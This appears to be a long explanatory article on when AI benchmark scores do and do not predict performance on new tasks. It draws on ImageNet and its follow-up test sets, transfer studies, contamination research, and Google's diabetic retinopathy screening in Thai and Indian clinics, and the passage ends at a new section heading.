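# When benchmark scores misforecast AI performance on new kinds of task, and when they forecast it well

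## How a benchmark score becomes a forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The items might be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or broken programs to repair. A system's score combines its marks on all the items into one number, usually a percentage. Researchers, companies and journalists then treat that score as a forecast of how well the system will do tasks that aren't in the benchmark. Some of these forecasts are accurate, but others are much too high or much too low.

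GSM8K is a popular benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The model reads a problem and returns a short answer, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's target as multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is the percentage of word problems the model gets right, so treating it as a measure of reasoning requires an inference. The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it inputs, memory and tools during a test. GSM8K's makers gave their model a calculator, and the same model may score differently without one.

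A task type is a kind of work with particular inputs, a required output and a way of judging success. A task is new relative to a benchmark if it differs from the benchmark in at least one of these. Correcting a pupil's handwritten working involves the same arithmetic as GSM8K but differs in all three: the input is handwriting, the output is a comment, and a teacher judges whether the comment was useful.

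A score of 80% means little without knowing what people score. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items, and claims that an AI is "human-level" or "superhuman" rest on comparison with it. The baseline depends heavily on which group is chosen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A panel of specialists would often set a much higher baseline, so *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, asks whether the people were average or expert, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks how many people there were, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. Older practice was looser, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's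 NLU?* (2023) concluded that claims of superhuman language understanding made at the time lacked adequate grounding.

### Why people extrapolate

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks back to the 1960s, when computer buyers ran the same program on rival machines to decide which to buy. By 1976 the US government was using libraries of mock programs for this. A mock file-management routine stood in for real file management, so the test was similar to the task it was used to forecast. In the 1980s researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted shared tests of a similarly practical kind. Raji and colleagues argue that the trouble began later, when people started to treat scores on particular collections, such as ImageNet (photographs) and GLUE (English sentences), as progress in vision or language generally.

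People also extrapolate from limited tests because nobody can write a benchmark for every job. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer client emails. No test covers that job, so the owner tries the model on a few things and generalises from the results.

Vafa and colleagues measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict its performance on another. They asked online participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. Across 18,972 such examples, people's responses were fairly predictable, and for most randomly paired questions they did not change their estimates at all. But in high-stakes settings, short interactions left people overconfident about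 the largest models in the study, including GPT-4.

A better model can do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The user sees the weaker model's limits and gives it only arithmetic. After seeing the stronger model do multivariable calculus, the user gives it all their mathematics, including single-variable calculus, and gets a higher error rate.

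### Level, rank and trend

People make three kinds of forecast from benchmark scores. In a level forecast, they predict that a system will score about as well on the new task as on the benchmark. In a rank forecast, they predict that the system with the higher benchmark score will also do better on the new task. In a trend forecast, they predict that past improvement will continue at a stated rate.

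An invented example shows how they can differ. Three models take a benchmark and then a new task, with two possible outcomes on the new task.

| Model | Benchmark | New task, "halved" | New task, "scrambled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 35 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 35 |

In the halved outcome, the rank forecast is entirely correct, but the level forecast is 30 to 40 points too high. In the scrambled outcome, the level forecast is still far off, and two of the three pairwise comparisons are wrong because A now beats both B and C.

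Suppose a buyer picks C to process invoices and plans for 20 errors in every hundred. If scores halve, the buyer still has the best model available but gets 60 errors in every hundred, which may be worse than having no model. If the models' ranking changes instead, C makes 65 errors, more than model A would have made.

A researcher builds model B from model A with a new training method, then model C from B with another, and reports a benchmark gain of ten points for each method. If gains are halved on the new task, both methods still helped, by five points each. If the models' order is scrambled instead, the method that produced B lowered performance on the new task by ten points, and other laboratories will now copy that method.

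The policymaker has written a rule that any system scoring above 50 on the benchmark may do the work unsupervised. All three models pass, but none of them reaches 50 on the new task in either outcome. Predicting the models' order correctly doesn't help, because the rule depends only on whether each score is above 50.

If the models came out a year apart, the benchmark also suggests a trend of ten points a year. If scores halve on the new task, the true pace there is five points a year, and C's successors would need eight more years to reach 80, C's benchmark score today. If the scores are scrambled instead, there is no steady trend to extrapolate.

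Forecasts can also be too low. If the three models had scored 90, 93 and 96 on the new task, a buyer who held off would have waited needlessly, and a policymaker who had set a danger threshold at 85 would have missed all three.

In practice, benchmark users divide along much the same lines. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who work with models in research, product development and policy. All three groups trusted benchmarks for comparing models with one another. Researchers mostly used them only for that, and one said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published. Product and policy people needed to know how good a model was in absolute terms, and often found that they could not learn this from benchmarks. A bad score could end a project, but a good score did not guarantee a launch. The sample is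 small and some participants were suggested by earlier ones, though the split is what one would expect given the decisions each group has to make.

There is some reason to trust how benchmarks rank models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that rankings on capability tests agreed about as strongly between tests with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between tests with the same label. Rankings on safety tests often agreed only weakly, even when the tests shared a label. Agreement between benchmarks does not establish predictive validity, which is how well scores on one test predict a separately measured outcome.

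### What comes between the score and the work

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer on the benchmark's items without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass under them and fail on a cow at the beach. It also describes a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the X-ray, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its prediction. Ordinary test items don't expose a shortcut, because they contain the same pattern as the training data.

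Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it is later used on. It exposes shortcuts the system has learned, but it can also lower accuracy when no simple shortcut is involved. In Koh, Sagawa and colleagues' *WILDS* (2020), a collection of such shifts, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

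Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, raises benchmark scores. It can also change the ranking of systems if it raises some scores more than others. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical rankings, and no model moved more than three places.

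*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a much worse case. In its experiment, four base models (models fresh from general training on text) kept generating text after answering a test question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the answers. When leaked items earned no credit, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. The model might have solved some of those items without the leak, so 68.55 is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. The two findings are compatible, because Xiao and Cheng studied an older generation of models, and in their simulation the ranking changed noticeably only once contamination favoured some models over others by about 16 percentage points.

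*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also gives a mild real example of the halved outcome. On 89 coding tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8%. On altered versions of the same tasks, they scored 62.5% and 68.0%. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stayed ahead, but both scores fell, and some of the fall may be because the altered tasks were harder.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from reaching the human baseline, because models can pass that baseline and still differ measurably from one another. The paper's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index runs from 0 to 1, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks examined scored 0.7 or higher.

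That count is uncertain because it depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute it as if a test of n items had only √n. On a test of 1,000 items where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, this adjustment gives an index of about 0.89, which they class as high saturation. Without it, the index is about 0.03, which they class as low. The order of benchmarks from most to least saturated is much more stable than the count. Whatever the count, a saturated benchmark is little help in forecasting how the leading systems will rank, and once scores reach the ceiling, their trend cannot show further improvement.

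### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, examined whether people who build benchmarks look into these things before publishing. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and filtered them by keyword and with a small language model. From the remaining papers, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 benchmarks.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, 32.4% included a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. These last two counts matter more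 for forecasting than the others.

Small choices in a benchmark's design can make its scores a poor basis for forecasts. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

The review omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and when two reviewers coded the same paper they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It also records what papers report rather than how well their benchmarks forecast. A benchmark with no error bars may still forecast well, but finding out requires measuring performance on the new task. Benchmark scores are gaining legal weight, but common standards lag behind. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what matters*,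 a plain-language summary of the review, that the EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments that draw on benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US government call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge in 2026.

### Judging a case

When someone says that a benchmark misled people, or that it predicted something well, five questions settle most of what the case is worth.

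1. Who drew the inference, and did they publish it or only imply it?
2. What changed between the test and the task?
3. Did anyone measure the same system on both?
4. Was the forecast too high or too low?
5. How long did the gap last?

The questions about the system and the duration are the easiest to skip. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting text to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on a 100-point scale. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, found prominent papers still using that result years later as evidence about "current" systems. The result was accurate for the original system, but nobody was using that system any more, and by 2019 a newer model already scored 69 on the same altered items.

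Bowman's wider complaint was that research on model failures lags behind current models. He sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, and none of them examined a model newer than summer 2019. He also warned about test sets made up only of items that some model got wrong, because any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a set built from its own mistakes, whatever its ability.

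A list of cases can't give a failure rate, because researchers and journalists write about failures and not about models that do about as well at work as their scores suggested. Nobody has counted those models. The selection is sometimes deliberate and reasonable. Koh and colleagues wanted hard problems for WILDS, so they included only shifts that substantially lowered performance. They left out shifts that had not appreciably lowered it, such as new locations for a driving system's object recognition and new users for a classifier of Yelp reviews. All ten shifts in WILDS are therefore failures, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often a shift lowers performance.

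## ImageNet accuracy and photographs from outside ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted into over 20,000 categories by workers hired online. Most quoted scores come from a smaller part of it, which was used in an annual contest from 2010 to 2017. The contest gave teams about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to train their models on, then scored the models on photographs that were not in the training set. The 1,000 categories include "restaurant", "water bottle" and 120 breeds of dog.

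For each photograph, a model gives a ranked list of guesses. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs whose stored label matches the first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the first five. The contest ranked teams by top-5 error, which is 100% minus top-5 accuracy. Top-5 error is fairer when a photograph shows two objects, such as a horse-drawn cart and a minibus, but only one counts as right.

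The winning error rate fell quickly. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, gives 28.2% for 2010, 16.4% for 2012 and 6.7% for 2014. The 2012 winner was a neural network, now known as AlexNet, and by 2014 all the top teams were using the same general kind of network. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

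### One person's 5.1%

The usual human baseline for ImageNet, a top-5 error of about 5%, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that this annotator had an error of 5.1% on 1,500 test images, while a second annotator had an error of 12.0%. The first annotator had practised on other ImageNet pictures to learn which categories existed, and used an interface that showed 13 example photographs beside each category name.

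In February 2015, a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% from six combined models, 0.16 percentage points below the human figure. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the team's paper, describes this in its subtitle as surpassing human-level performance on ImageNet. (The 2026 textbook credits ResNet, which won the contest later in 2015, with being the first to pass the human figure, but the February result came earlier.) The human figure comes from only 1,500 images, so its sampling error is about 1.1 points either way. The February result therefore doesn't show that the combined models were better than even that one annotator. ResNet's 3.57% is outside that margin. Both results were much better than the second annotator's.

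The people and the models also made different mistakes. Many human errors came from confusing similar species or breeds, or from forgetting that a category existed. A model trained on hundreds of examples of each breed has a large advantage there. The Microsoft model's worst categories were "letter opener" (49% error), "spotlight" (38%) and "restaurant" (36%), where the right answer often depends on the rest of the scene. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) states that the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

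### A second test set by the same recipe

By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing between models for years by comparing their accuracy on the same ImageNet images. They could have been fitting their designs to the quirks of those images, in which case much of the improvement in accuracy would not carry over to new ones.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding the test set. They collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in roughly the same period. They then showed online workers grids of 48 pictures, with instructions based on the original ones, and asked them to pick those that belonged to a given category. Each grid included some of the old ImageNet pictures, so the team could measure how often workers picked those and choose new pictures that were picked at similar rates. The new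 test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten for each category.

Every model did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 points.

| Model | Original top-1 (%) | ImageNetV2 top-1 (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

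The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the old test to 90% on the new one, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well, with new accuracy equal to about 1.11 times the old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so a model that gained ten points on the old test gained about eleven on the new one.

If later models had scored higher because they overfit the old images, their gains should have shrunk on new images, but the gains grew slightly. Recht and colleagues concede that years of reusing the old images could still have caused the same fixed drop in accuracy for every model, which their experiment couldn't detect.

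"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" favors the explanation that models were less accurate on the new images because those images are slightly harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, the researchers made two more test sets from the same pool, using pictures that workers had picked more often.

| Share of workers who picked the average image | Change in average top-1 accuracy (points) |
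|---|---|
| 73% (ImageNetV2) | −11.8 |
| 85% | −3.2 |
| 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 categories, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points across them, about as much as it varies among all the models that came after AlexNet. An ImageNet score therefore depends a great deal on how obvious the pictures are. But this doesn't fully explain why models found ImageNetV2 harder. Workers picked the original test images 71% of the time and ImageNetV2's very slightly more often, so by this measure ImageNetV2 should have been very slightly easier. The team could not explain what made its pictures harder. The team also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images, and found that the pictures hardest for the models were not significantly harder for people.

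### Household objects at odd angles

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately changes much more than ImageNetV2, which changes as little as possible. People post photographs on Flickr for others to look at, so a chair in a Flickr photograph usually stands upright, facing the camera, in a room where one would expect a chair. A model can learn to rely on the object's usual orientation and setting.

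To remove these regularities, the team paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app assigned each worker an object and a room to put it in (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom). An animated box then showed which of 50 rotations to turn the object to and which of three angles to photograph it from. The app chose these settings at random. It never showed a picture of the object, because workers might then have looked for one just like it. The 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000. They rejected many because workers had photographed a picture of the object on a screen.

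ObjectNet has 313 categories, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same categories. ResNet-152's top prediction was correct 29% of the time. Its accuracy was 60% to 80% on plungers and safety pins, but less than 5% on plates and pitchers. In a preliminary check with seven people, human accuracy was around 95%.

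Because the settings were random, Barbu and colleagues could measure how each one affected accuracy. The difference between the best and worst settings was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. When they counted only the favourable settings, accuracy was nearly as high as on ImageNet. The pictures were otherwise easy, with the object in the middle of the frame and little in front of it.

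Retraining on ObjectNet pictures helped less than it usually does on new datasets. Retraining on eight pictures per category raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 per category raised it to only 50%. The models again ranked in broadly the same order on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. A buyer could therefore have used ImageNet scores to choose well among the six, but the chosen model would still have failed on most ObjectNet pictures.

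### Why the scores fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how new accuracy can be lower than old accuracy and still be predictable from it. Every image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and every classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Averaging over all the images gives

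accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, to accuracy gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in the skill s. The probit accuracies on two test sets with different μ and σ are both linear in the same skill, so each is a linear function of the other.

Suppose σ is 1 on both tests and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A classifier with skill 1 drops from 76% to 64%, and one with skill 2 drops from 92% to 86%. The classifiers stay in the same order and the better one loses less accuracy, as on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true cause.

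Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used more than 3,000 trained models to test how general the pattern is. They trained models on one set of images, tested them on that kind of image and on a shifted kind, and fitted a line on the probit scale. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line. R² was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, across 219 models. It was 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS, so accuracy on the original kind of image forecast the models' ranking very well there, even though it forecast their level of accuracy badly because accuracy is much lower in Africa than in the Americas. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training longer or on more images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

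The pattern has exceptions that aren't obvious in advance. Models that all scored 95% on familiar tissue slides scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a hospital missing from the training data. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, independently for each pixel, gave an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their theoretical model, in which the line depends on the shift preserving the structure of the data, though they admit that the theory doesn't explain why the line holds for fog but not for plain noise.

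Training on other data can also put a model on a different line. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on wildlife pictures. On satellite images, networks followed the same line whether or not they had first trained on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet helps with wildlife cameras in new places because it shows animals from many angles, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above. This explanation is a guess, but it mattered later, when models began to train on far more data than ImageNet.

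### Three studies of transfer

The tests so far used new photographs of categories the models had already learned. People often take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on their own labelled pictures for a different task. This reuse is called transfer, and the further training is called fine-tuning. The forecast here is that a network with higher ImageNet accuracy will also do better on the new task after fine-tuning.

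Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le tested that forecast in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), using 12 datasets of foods, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, textures, scenes and general objects. In some tests they fine-tuned the whole network, and in others they froze it and trained only a simple classifier on top. Accuracy on the new datasets correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet.

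Kornblith later co-authored a study with quite different results, *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023). The team used six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and tuned the training settings for each network. The table covers only the networks above 70% on ImageNet and puts every measure of success on a scale from 0 to 100.

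| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for ten more ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Eye disease in retina photographs | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Disease on cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

A flat line can mean that the task is easy, as with the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. But scores on the retina photographs had room to improve. The winner of a public contest reached 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors' grades, well above the scores Fang and colleagues got. They could raise their networks' scores by 0.03 by varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures, whereas moving from a 70% ImageNet network to an 83% one would add about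 0.001, by the slope in the table.

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on household objects, using DollarStreet, a set of 38,000 photographs taken by households in 54 countries, and the similar GeoDE. For each test, they fitted a line against ImageNet accuracy. Based on these lines, models gained 1.18 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.46 on ObjectNet for every point gained on ImageNet, but only 0.53 on DollarStreet. They report up to 2.5 times more progress on the standard robustness tests than on household objects across regions, though the average gain on three of the standard tests is 2.7 times the gain on DollarStreet.

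On DollarStreet, accuracy on photographs from European homes rose almost twice as fast as on those from African homes, so the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions, and better models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

All three studies can be right because their datasets differed, most importantly in where the pictures came from. Fang and colleagues looked up the sources of the 12 datasets from 2018 and found that all of them came from the web, often through the same kinds of keyword search that built ImageNet. Their own six came from field cameras, clinics, microscopes and satellites. Their procedure did not explain the difference in results, because they found the strong correlation again when they applied it to CIFAR-10, one of the original 12. Dataset size and the number of categories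 did not explain the difference either.

Similarity to ImageNet images is still a poor guide to which tasks will benefit. The task that gained the most used microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, while a task using ordinary photographs of cassava leaves gained almost nothing.

The trend also depends on which models are included. With AlexNet and other early networks, Fang and colleagues' results, too, appear to show a strong upward trend. The early jump in ImageNet accuracy carried over to practical tasks, but most of the later refinements didn't. Someone who checked the forecast in 2015 and found it sound would have had little warning that it would soon stop working.

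Richards and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy predicted DollarStreet accuracy very well, with an R² of 0.93. A person could safely have used ImageNet accuracy to choose between two models for household photographs, but a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of only about five points on DollarStreet.

Fang and colleagues found that, for four of their six practical datasets, a network's average score on the other five predicted its rank significantly better than its ImageNet score did.

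### Vision models since then

In 2019 Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was closing. They expected the benefit of more data to level off and thought the next big improvement might come from large changes in architecture. Within about two years the gap had nearly disappeared. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million pictures with captions. Richards and colleagues list its accuracy as 76.2% on ImageNet and 72.3% on ObjectNet, a gap of about 4 points, compared with more than 40 for earlier models. A forecast based on the trend among models from 2012 to 2018 would therefore have been much too pessimistic. The result fits Miller and colleagues' observation that training on other data can make a model more accurate outside ImageNet than the earlier trend predicts. However, the best CLIP model was still 17 points less accurate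 on DollarStreet's worst region than on its best.

The leading systems of 2026 are general models that take both pictures and text, and they make some visual judgements more accurately than people. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgements about where objects are relative to one another, including after an imagined movement. People answered 87.2% of questions such as which of two things is closer to a third correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% correctly. On questions about whether or how many objects are within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the exact margins are uncertain.

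Models still have trouble with other simple-looking visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets full credit for a family only if it is consistently right across the variants and repeated tries.

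The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. By the stricter measure, they averaged 85.8% and the top scorer reached 92.4%. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) identifies the top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

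The 73% is a share of errors, so it can't be used to predict how often a model will misread a picture. It also depends on how many picture questions the benchmark contains and how the team chose them. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores are probably lower than on easy questions picked at random. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate benchmark that tests intuitive judgements about images, shows a similar but less pronounced pattern. Of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models, 53% came from misreading something visible in the picture and only 5% from faulty abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were wrong inferences about things the picture implied but didn't show.

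## Medical image readers in hospitals and clinics

The ImageNet studies looked at whether skill with everyday photographs carries over to other pictures. Makers of medical software often start from a network trained on ImageNet, but they then train and test it on medical images, so the benchmark and the clinic involve the same kind of picture and the same diagnosis. The two differ in the hospital, the camera, the mix of patients and what happens to a patient after the software gives its answer.

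### Google's eye-disease software

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, but early treatment greatly lowers the risk, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and look for signs of damage. In 2016 a Google team, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, described a neural network that reads these photographs.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. With the threshold set to favor sensitivity, the 2016 network had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% on 9,963 American images, and 96.1% and 93.9% on 1,748 French images. A panel of at least seven ophthalmologists had decided the correct answers by majority vote.

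Thailand had an obvious use for Google's software for reading eye photographs, because it had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, at what Google's team called "human specialist level".

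The software had also done well on Thai photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 stored images from the national screening programme. Its sensitivity was 97%, compared with 74% for the graders, and its specificity was 96%, compared with 98%. But the researchers used only images clear enough to grade.

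*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses at 11 Thai clinics used Google's image-reading software. Google had designed the software to reject any image below a quality threshold, and *MIT Technology Review* reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or partly dark.

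When the software rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing images. The software also ran on remote servers, so clinics with slow internet connections had to wait for results. A nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of one morning.

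None of these problems is a wrong diagnosis. The slow connections and long trips come from the clinics and the referral rule, and people could fix them without changing the model. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the referral rule during the study, so that eye specialists checked rejected images against the patient's medical records before sending anyone elsewhere. The rejections are harder to attribute to either the clinics or the model, because they depend on both the lighting in the room and a threshold that Google chose. A test that contains only gradable images can't show how often rejections will happen.

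### Accuracy on real patients

The accuracy results from Thai clinics, published two years later, were much more favourable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software gave its reading on the spot, and regional retina specialists then read every image as a safety check. A separate group of specialists decided the right answers. The software caught 91.4% of patients with vision-threatening disease, and the regional specialists caught 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both.

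The two papers describe software that was accurate and awkward to use at the same time, not a failure followed by a recovery. Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside an accuracy study, almost certainly the one reported in the other paper, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in the accuracy study.

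Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the accuracy study did not show that on-the-spot results make patients more likely to attend a referral, or that the software saves staff time. More screening also does little good if there are too few specialists to treat the people it finds.

Indian clinics have used the software on a much larger scale. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs after the software had screened about 600,000 people. They also collected the earlier results, so readers can follow one system from its test sets to routine use.

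| Setting | What counted as disease | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American test set, 2016 | Moderate or worse, or macular swelling | 97.5 | 93.4 |
| French test set, 2016 | Moderate or worse, or macular swelling | 96.1 | 93.9 |
| Stored Thai images, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| Patients in India, 2019 (two model versions) | Moderate or worse | 89–93 | 92–98 |
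| Thai clinics, 2022 | Vision-threatening | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Indian clinics, 2025 | Sight-threatening | 95.9 | 94.9 |

The 2016 forecast of performance levels held up well. Sensitivity on live patients was about 2 to 9 points lower than on the American test set, and specificity hardly changed. The definition of disease varies between rows, so differences of a few points don't mean much. Google employees took part in all of these studies, and the 2025 check used only images on which three graders agreed, which probably left out some of the hardest ones.

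The software still rejected many photographs in the 2025 sample. It called 947 (20.9%) ungradable, while the human graders called 596 (13.1%) ungradable. It graded fewer photographs, 674, as showing moderate or worse retinopathy. The share of ungradable images was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients. Brant and colleagues explain that the makers set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis. A stricter threshold raises the reported accuracy but sends more people for a second examination.

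Other companies' products have had more mixed results. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven systems on images from 23,724 American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In a later English comparison, eight systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, but they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. If England used the best of the eight as a first filter, human graders would have 77% fewer cases to read, compared with 26% fewer if it used the worst. A health service that compared these products only on sensitivity to advanced disease would see almost no difference between them.

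### Chest X-rays from another hospital

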